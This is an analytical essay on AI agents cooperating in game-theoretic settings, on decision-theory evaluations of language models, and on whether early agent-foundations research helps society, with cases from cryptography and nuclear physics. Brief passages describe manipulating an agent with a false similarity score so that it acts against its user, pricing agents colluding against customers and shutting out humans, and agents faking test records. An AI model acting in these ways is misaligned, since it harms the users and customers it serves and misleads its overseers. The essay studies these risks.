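Models that can't read each other's code mostly defect unless something else gives them a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player has an incentive not to. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In games played only once, all of them defected nearly every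 time except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added different ways of supporting cooperation. In the results below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| What the researchers added | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
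|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with long histories of past dealings | 23% | Not calculated |
| New partners, with each partner's own recent record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

The mediator is the closest of these to program equilibrium. Each model can let the mediator move on its behalf, and everyone knows the mediator's complete plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and defect otherwise. A player that refuses to delegate then gets at most 1 instead of 2, like a company that abandons CliqueBot. Neither player has to prove anything about the other. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that mediators and contracts may have worked best because models can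 easily see how they change the game, whereas a long history is hard to interpret.

CoopEval didn't include games in which players read each other's code. In all the versions it tested, the models usually explained their choices at least partly in terms of self-interest. This is encouraging for anyone running a marketplace for agents with unknown goals, because it suggests that good rules can help even when the agents don't care about each other.

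### Playing against something similar

Two agents that run on the same model can know something about each other without reading each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose I expect the other player to make the same change I do with probability *b*. If we both cooperate, I get 2. If I switch to defecting, I get 1 if the other player also switches and 3 if not. My expected payoff from switching is *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3, or 3 − 2*b*, which is less than 2 whenever *b* is above one half. If *b* is 0.8, for example, defecting earns 1.4 on average and cooperating earns 2.

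Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory, and one-boxers apply it to Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory, which favours taking both boxes, still recommends defecting.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never above that level. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Each figure comes from only ten answers, but the differences between the models are large.

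Many models trusted the similarity score too easily. Some still cooperated when they were told that it came from comparing random coin tosses. With scores calculated from their real answers to moral questions, the models got about 73% of the possible gain from cooperating. With scores from a very hard exam, on which their answers often differed, they got less than 2%. Someone who wanted an agent to cooperate against its user's interests might only have to give it a false score.

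Questions about Newcomb's problem test the same kind of reasoning more directly. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of such questions. They found that more capable models were more likely to take one box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*. In a June 2025 test, every model took one box. The current set, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 ask about a model's own attitudes. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same link between capability and evidential attitudes in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

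Some of the attitude questions measure more than a model's attitude toward decision theories. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one about Alice, who has written a program that will train an AI to act more in line with causal decision theory. The question is whether an assistant must warn her. "No" counts as the causal answer, but a model might prefer evidential decision theory and still think the assistant has no duty to warn her.

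Training can also change these attitudes. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. For each situation, the researchers collected 16 of the model's answers, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that did better than average. Suppose the model cooperates in 12 answers and defects in 4. A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it averages (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.5. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it averages 24/15, or 1.6. The training therefore favours defection, although the model would earn 1 every time if it always cooperated and nothing if it always defected.

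After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to produce, so we can't tell how strong it would be in commercial training. But the result shows that developers could unintentionally change how copies of a model treat one another.

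No model in these experiments cooperated because it had found a proof based on Löb's theorem. The models used tit-for-tat, mediators, contracts and estimates of similarity, which are all simpler. *Math for AI safety* describes an automated system that writes proofs in Lean that pairs of programs will cooperate, so computers can do this kind of reasoning when people set them up for it. But agents would have to publish code that others can analyse, and a large neural network is far too complicated for anyone to prove much about its choices. Program equilibrium already helps explain why some arrangements between real agents work, but Löbian cooperation between them is still only a possibility.

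### A million operations

Agents that deal with each other can quickly produce an enormous number of interactions. If about 1,400 agents each deal once with every other, they have nearly a million dealings. In 2020 Critch worked out how reliable each operation has to be at this scale. To be 55% confident that a million operations are all safe, one needs a confidence *p* in each such that

*p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, so *p* ≈ 0.9999994.

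That is about 99.99994%, or a risk of six in ten million per operation.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of the same model. At the other extreme, if a million copies always fail together, 55% confidence in one is enough for 55% confidence in all, but any failure involves all million copies.

Real copies are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in every 1,000 operations, and that without the flaw it never fails. The chance of failure in each operation is then one in 100,000.

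| | Failures are independent | Copies share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in each operation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average number of failures in a million operations | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures | About 0.005% | About 99% |
| What a bad outcome looks like | Around ten scattered failures | About 1,000 failures from one cause |

Correlation between agents' mistakes makes it much more likely that there will be no mistakes at all, but it also makes the bad cases much worse. A hospital system that can deal with ten unrelated mistakes may not cope with 1,000 mistakes of the same kind in one afternoon. Agents that predict each other can make such failures even worse. For example, if many copies of a trading agent expect the others to sell, they may all sell because of that expectation and so make it true.

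As with proofs about self-modification, a guarantee that nobody can exploit DUPOC doesn't get weaker over a million games. But it depends on a correct proof checker, and on the published code being the code that runs. If every copy uses the same faulty checker, an opponent can exploit them all in the same way.

### Who benefits when machines cooperate?

Cooperation between AI agents could prevent a lot of waste. Suppose two companies are each about to spend $1 million on a lawsuit that will probably end in a draw. Each would drop the case if it could be sure the other would too. If their agents could verify this about each other, both companies would save the money without relying on each other's good intentions. Similar arrangements might help countries avoid much more damaging conflicts, though governments would be far less willing to reveal how their military systems make decisions.

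The same ability could help companies cheat their customers. For example, two shops might sell the same product, which costs them $6 per unit. Every day, 100 customers buy it from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal.

| Prices | Profit of each shop | What customers pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | $200 | $1,000 |
| One charges $9, the other $10 | $300 for the cheaper shop, nothing for the other | $900 |
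| Both charge $9 | $150 | $900 |

For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping the price at $10. Two DUPOC-style pricing programs would keep it there without needing to exchange messages or agree on anything, and customers would pay $100 more a day. Tewolde et al. and Kundu et al. both warn that methods for helping agents cooperate could also help them collude against other people.

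Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that open code would make agents easier for regulators to audit, and it would certainly be easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network. But an inspector could still misread one of these pricing programs, which cuts the price unless it finds a proof that the other shop will charge $10. An inspector who knows about Löb's theorem would expect the shops to collude, while to others the code would look like healthy competition. Most of the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues asked would probably have expected the shops to compete. If companies ever use such programs, regulators will need Löb's theorem to understand them, even though nobody needed it to build them.

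People may also be shut out. A person has no source code to publish, so a DUPOC can't prove that an honest customer will keep a promise. It will defect against that customer while cooperating with other machines. People could send programs to deal on their behalf, but they would have to trust those programs, and machines would treat anyone who couldn't get a program they can verify as a likely cheat.

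## Does finding a result early help society prepare for it?

Before shops start using pricing programs, regulators should know that two such programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In 2013, the defender of MIRI's research hoped that agent foundations in general would similarly give people more time to explore the consequences. If the extra time helps, premise 3 of the dilemma is false, because a result that developers would have found anyway could still be worth having sooner.

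### The argument from preparation

The argument has four premises:

1. The result will have consequences for society.
2. People can find it now, earlier than they otherwise would.
3. Knowing it suggests a useful preparation that people wouldn't otherwise make.
4. Somebody will carry out that preparation in time.

For the pricing programs, the first premise depends on whether shops ever use programs that search for proofs about each other. The second is already true, since Critch published the theorem in 2016. As for the third, a regulator could run competing shops' programs against each other before allowing them, and see whether the price stays at $10. A regulator could run this test without knowing Löb's theorem, but might then see no reason to test programs whose code looks competitive. The fourth premise requires an agency that has the legal power to demand the code and has staff who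 can test it.

Other results fail on other premises. Soares and Yudkowsky came to doubt the second premise because they no longer expected significant results soon enough. The proof that no program can always predict other programs satisfies the first two premises, but a hospital can't use it to decide which AI system to buy. Even a correct, early and specific warning can fail to reach anyone who will act on it.

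### Demands that people can meet

In a 2020 survey of AI research areas, Critch wrote that early research can help by anticipating governance demands. These are social or political pressures for a technology to produce or avoid some effect on society, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should not lead to human extinction". Critch thinks that researchers can fulfil these demands by finding methods that work, and so legitimise them, making it widely accepted that they are reasonable.

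Legislators rarely require something that experts say nobody can do. If the necessary method is ten years of research away, a large company can easily argue that the demand is unrealistic. That argument is harder to make if the method is a year away, and harder still if it already exists. Once one company meets the demand, its competitors can no longer plausibly call it impossible.

Suppose a legislature in 2030 wants banks to use only AI agents whose safety an outside inspector can verify. If the banks can truthfully reply that no one knows how to verify this, the bill will probably fail. If researchers published a method in 2027 that works only for agents making small payments, the legislature can start by applying the requirement to those agents. A partial solution is therefore useful, as long as the researchers are honest about how much they have solved. Critch warns against exaggerating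 a method's completeness, because people would then stop trusting claims that a demand is feasible.

An impossibility theorem can also help people avoid making a demand that nobody can meet. For example, a legislature might require every AI, before it hands over to a successor that reasons in the same formal system, to prove that everything the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent AI of the relevant kind could comply. Legislators who knew this could ask for an outside check instead. However, a company might wrongly cite the same theorem to claim that nobody can guarantee anything about AI.

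Critch's argument shows how research can make it easier to turn a demand into law, but not that the demand is a good one. For example, an established company may support a safety rule mainly because its smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

Critch also gave ten research areas entirely subjective scores out of ten. One score was for how much new contributions help with existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. Another was for how much people learn about existential safety by working in the area. Five of the areas scored as follows:

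| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Computational social choice (using algorithms to make group decisions) | 7 | 7 |
| Interpretability (making AI systems' reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 |

Agent foundations scored higher than any other area for educational value. Critch thought it did the best job of questioning assumptions about safety that might be wrong, and wanted people to understand the basic operations of agents because society will repeat them millions of times. Its score of 3 for helpfulness reflects a risk of misuse. For example, a very good understanding of how people make decisions might help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build an extremely powerful decision-making system whose goals conflict with human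 survival. So Critch didn't expect an arbitrary contribution to help much, but thought ones aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful.

The argument from governance demands therefore supports interpretability more strongly than it supports agent foundations. But the theory did influence the ratings. Critch valued interpretability partly because institutions that can understand each other's AI may cooperate more easily, and cited work in agent foundations as evidence for this.

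### Starting now or waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the reasons for working on a distant danger early with the reasons for waiting. The main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer might find that a different danger or a different part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord treats this last possibility as one risk among several, while the first half of the dilemma treats it as certain for every result that developers need.

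The main reason for starting technical research early is serial depth, meaning that some steps can't begin until others are finished. Suppose a safety standard for AI needs a definition, then a theorem, then tests on real systems, and then a committee's approval, and that each stage takes at least three years. The standard will take at least 12 years however many people work on it, so adding researchers later can't make up for a late start. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of any other factor, and noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most.

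Some kinds of early work, such as checking the overall direction, learning skills, raising money or recruiting others, depend much less on foreseeing what a problem will require. Ord thought that specific research done early might well have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. He still saw a place for some early research, because it can show whether a danger is real and make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

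A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Global Priorities Project essay added that researchers learn things from working on a concrete problem that they would never learn by planning. Another commenter imagined that AI might become dangerous in either 10 or 50 years, and that most safety research would begin after 20. Early researchers would then do a large share of the work that could help in the 10-year case. Someone replied that early researchers also take the easiest problems, which leaves less for those who come later, so the effects should cancel out. But they cancel out only if later researchers have time to do the work, which they wouldn't in the 10-year case.

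When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and researchers had to guess what such AI would look like. The warning about nearsightedness fits much early work in agent foundations quite well, since its researchers mostly didn't have neural networks in mind. By 2026 people can study highly capable systems directly, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait. But research that needs 12 years of sequential work may now finish too late.

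Early work also takes attention from nearer problems. AI agents already fake records of tests, and a logician who spends three years on a theory of self-trust isn't working on that problem. How much society loses depends on what the logician would have done instead. A good logician may be a mediocre engineer, and might not have worked on AI at all without an interesting theorem to prove. Funders can switch between problems more easily than researchers can, so this loss matters more to their decisions.

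### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that preparing properly for some result would save society $10 billion. The expected benefit of finding the result early is then

$10 billion × P(relevant) × P(otherwise too late) × P(preparation uses it),

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. The numbers below are invented, and are meant only to show how the estimate works.

| | Sceptic | Moderate | Enthusiast |
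|---|---|---|---|
| The result is relevant | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| It would otherwise come too late | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Preparation uses it | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| All three | 0.005% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Expected benefit | $500,000 | $60 million | $1 billion |

The sceptic's individual estimates are 10 or 20 times lower than the enthusiast's, but the expected benefit is 2,000 times lower. People can disagree far more about the value of the research than about any single step. Dewey's estimate of about 10% can't replace the first number, because it was the chance that the research would significantly help, which already combines several steps.

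According to the dilemma, one of the first two factors is zero. If developers don't need a result, it is irrelevant, so the first factor is zero. If they do need it, they will find it anyway, which supposedly makes the second factor zero.

A defender of early research has to show that some results are both relevant and likely to come too late without it. Estimating these two chances separately and multiplying them can give the wrong answer. Suppose that developers need five out of ten results and will find those in time, while the other five would come too late but have no consequences. A randomly chosen result has a 50% chance of being relevant and a 50% chance of coming too late. Multiplying these gives 25%, but none of the ten results is both. The best candidates for being both are results that developers need only for safety, because developers can sell a system without them.

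The dilemma doesn't cover the third factor, whether anyone uses the result to prepare. A result could pass both of the dilemma's tests and still be useless because nobody acts on it.

The formula also leaves out harm, and when the chance of helping is small, even a small chance of harm can outweigh the benefit. If publishing the result has a 1% chance of speeding up AI in a way that costs society $10 billion, the expected harm is $100 million, which turns the moderate's gain of $60 million into a loss of $40 million.

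### A warning about encryption

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could break much of the encryption that people were starting to use on the internet. One common method, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Shor's algorithm finds them by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example:

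1. Choose a number, such as 2, and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then the same four again, so the pattern repeats every four steps.
2. Halve the length of the pattern and raise the chosen number to that power, which gives 2² = 4.
3. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15.

For larger numbers, the two neighbours usually only share a factor with the number, and some starting choices fail, but both problems are easy to handle. The hard part is finding the length of the pattern, which can be astronomically large for a number with hundreds of digits. There is no known fast way to do this on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can work on many powers at once so that wrong answers tend to cancel out.

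Nobody had a quantum computer that could do this in 1994, but the result showed which mathematical problems were no longer a safe basis for encryption, so cryptographers could look for others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024, 30 years after Shor's discovery. That last stage alone took eight years, much longer than in Ord's business examples.

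An early start helps even if a quantum computer that can break current encryption is decades away. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the hospital needs 8 years to change its encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old method in 25 years. Records sent just before the change must stay secret until year 28, but attackers can read them from year 25, so the hospital should have started changing its encryption three years ago.

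The preparation also helped against a different threat. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. NIST's new standards use different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. Both companies had expected to switch to the new standards in several years, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Without Shor's warning, there would probably have been no finished standards to switch to, and developing them might have taken years.

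The quantum-resistant replacements aren't certain to be safe either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, researchers using Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. No system in use was affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness depends on being able to change algorithms quickly rather than on trust in any one of them. Similarly, a company that can quickly stop or replace an AI agent may have some protection even if it prepared for the wrong failure.

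This case is a counterexample to premise 3 of the dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On this view, legitimate researchers have a reason to find a weakness first because somebody will find it anyway. The same reasoning could apply to a theorem showing how to make an AI agent cooperate against its user's interests.

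But few results in agent foundations are as exact as Shor's. An RSA key is a number, so a theorem about numbers applies directly to every key. A language model is not a tiling agent, and nobody can say how closely it resembles one. The result about DUPOC comes closer to Shor's because it applies exactly to programs that follow the right rule with a large enough search limit. But nobody has to use DUPOC, while businesses all over the world came to depend on RSA.

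### What Szilárd knew, and when

Katja Grace examined for MIRI whether the physicist Leó Szilárd was another good example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and prepared for it, and found that the story was only partly true. In 1933 Szilárd, who had fled Germany for England, realised that a nucleus that absorbed one neutron and released two could start a chain reaction. If each event causes two more, after 80 doublings the reaction involves about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilárd patented the idea in 1934, had the British government keep the patent secret, and warned that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

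Szilárd did not know of any reaction that would do this. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that the patent assumed a phenomenon nobody had observed. Szilárd had some wrong ideas about what it might be, and wanted to start testing with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Physicists who ignored the warning therefore had good reasons. The patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, and MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's conclusions, leaves open which of these Szilárd wanted it to do.

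At the end of 1938, researchers in Germany discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Szilárd had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, and quickly saw that uranium might sustain one. The danger now depended mainly on how many neutrons each split released, which physicists could measure.

Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilárd asked the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep work on the subject secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a bomb that would probably never work, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the bomb would work. Fermi eventually agreed to delay publication because two of three colleagues wanted to.

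Szilárd's group proposed that physicists send their papers to journals, to get credit for their discoveries, but that the journals wait to print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark could exchange copies privately. Several American groups and leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot and two colleagues in Paris did not. They valued open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and feared losing credit and funding. They also believed the secret was already out, partly because an American news service had confused their discovery with a harmless result from Washington.

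In April 1939 they published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is more than enough to make a chain reaction conceivable. Scientists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments, and official research began. So one group's refusal defeated the plan, even though most of the others had agreed.

Later attempts at secrecy worked better. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and tried to use deuterium instead, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but according to MIRI's summary, the German programme was far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also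 hindered Szilárd's own side, because British scientists continued to think carbon was a poor choice.

Keeping a result secret also requires researchers to recognise that it is sensitive. In May 1940 Louis Turner agreed to delay a paper explaining how a reactor could make a new element, later called plutonium, that would be suitable for bombs. The next month, two physicists in California published the first step of the process because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Protests about this helped persuade American physicists to let a committee review their papers before publication.

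Szilárd also tried to alert the US government, most famously through a 1939 letter from Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt. Wellerstein doubts that this affected when the United States built the bomb. The turning point came in 1941, when British scientists persuaded American officials that a bomb was feasible. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd's most important contribution was the campaign for secrecy, which got physicists used to reviewing papers for security reasons. The people who set up the secrecy system expected it to be temporary, but much of it became permanent.

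People who foresee a dangerous technology may also respond by building it. Szilárd feared what a nuclear chain reaction could do, and then helped Fermi build the first reactor. Near the end of the war, Szilárd, Niels Bohr and the science administrator Vannevar Bush correctly predicted a nuclear arms race. Bush argued for international control of the bomb before any other country had one, but governments never established such control. Wellerstein adds that many people at the time foresaw wars with nuclear rockets but did little in response except invest in the rockets.

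| Case | What people knew | What was missing | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's algorithm, 1994 | Exactly which methods a large quantum computer would break | The computer | Replace those methods |
| Szilárd's patent, 1934 | A bomb might be possible if a certain reaction existed | The reaction | Look for it and try to keep it secret |
| Uranium, early 1939 | Neutrons could split uranium | The number of neutrons released | Measure it, withhold results and warn governments |
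| Most agent theory, 2026 | How some idealised agents behave | A measure of how closely real systems resemble them | Little, until someone can measure this |

Most agent theory resembles Szilárd's patent more than Shor's algorithm. Its theorems describe what follows if an agent has certain properties, and researchers don't yet know to what extent real agents have them. Szilárd's early thinking was still useful because it prepared at least one person to recognise the danger when the evidence arrived. Critch's high score for the educational value of agent foundations is consistent with this. Such preparation is a good reason for some people to know the theory, but a weaker reason to expect governments to act on it now.

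### Publishing or keeping quiet

In 2018 MIRI made most of its new research private by default. It would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) describes the central worry that ideas for making AI safe might also help people make it more powerful, and that it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will.

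Soares gave two examples of how publishing a safety idea could affect how powerful AI becomes. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits instead of single numbers. If a number is between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, its square root is between about 1.97 and 2.03. This helps people avoid unnoticed errors but doesn't make computers faster, so a safety idea of this kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers developed machine learning, even though nobody can recognise cats in photographs with it alone and a programmer can build a neural network that does so without thinking much about the theory. An idea of this kind might make AI more powerful many years after someone publishes it.

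Soares also reported that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because these might lead to dangerous ideas. They could think more freely at private retreats, where they could have an idea and decide later whether it was safe to share. He didn't think outsiders were missing much, since most of the work was still too confused to be useful to them.

MIRI expected withholding its results to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback, fewer chances to work with outsiders, and more difficulty hiring and raising money. Other researchers might also waste time rediscovering those results. In the same announcement, Soares mentioned having found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

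Secrecy conflicts with the argument from preparation, because people can't prepare for a result they haven't heard of. MIRI could have told selected developers about a result, which might be enough if they were the only people who needed to act. But Critch's argument requires publication, since a legislature can't show that a demand is reasonable by citing a method that nobody outside one institute has seen.

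Critch took the danger of misuse seriously but thought strict secrecy was unnecessary in agent foundations, because fundamental theory is hard to communicate even on purpose, let alone by accident. Critch recommended applying results to interpretability, fairness, accountability and group decisions, but did not think that using them to speed up AI in general was obviously good. Critch also worried about the pace of AI more broadly, and thought that even progress in getting AI to do what its users want would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time for international treaties.

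Both arguments look weaker in 2026. A theory that few people can follow is less safe from misuse now that an AI can read an obscure paper and work out its implications. On the other hand, Soares acknowledged that the danger of speeding up AI would matter less if deep learning was already close to producing extremely capable systems. Companies have since built such systems without agent foundations, so one more theorem about self-trust probably won't speed them up much. A result that would let an AI safely rewrite itself is riskier, because developers might use it to automate more of their research.

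Anthropic and OpenAI took a third approach with their discoveries about encryption. They promptly told the US government, worked with it on what to disclose and when, and told the public to change systems while keeping their methods secret. A theorist who discovered that a widely used kind of pricing agent tends to collude could similarly tell regulators and the agent's developers before publishing the details. This approach works best when the discoverer knows who is at risk and what they should change, and nobody yet knows either for a new definition of trust between agents.
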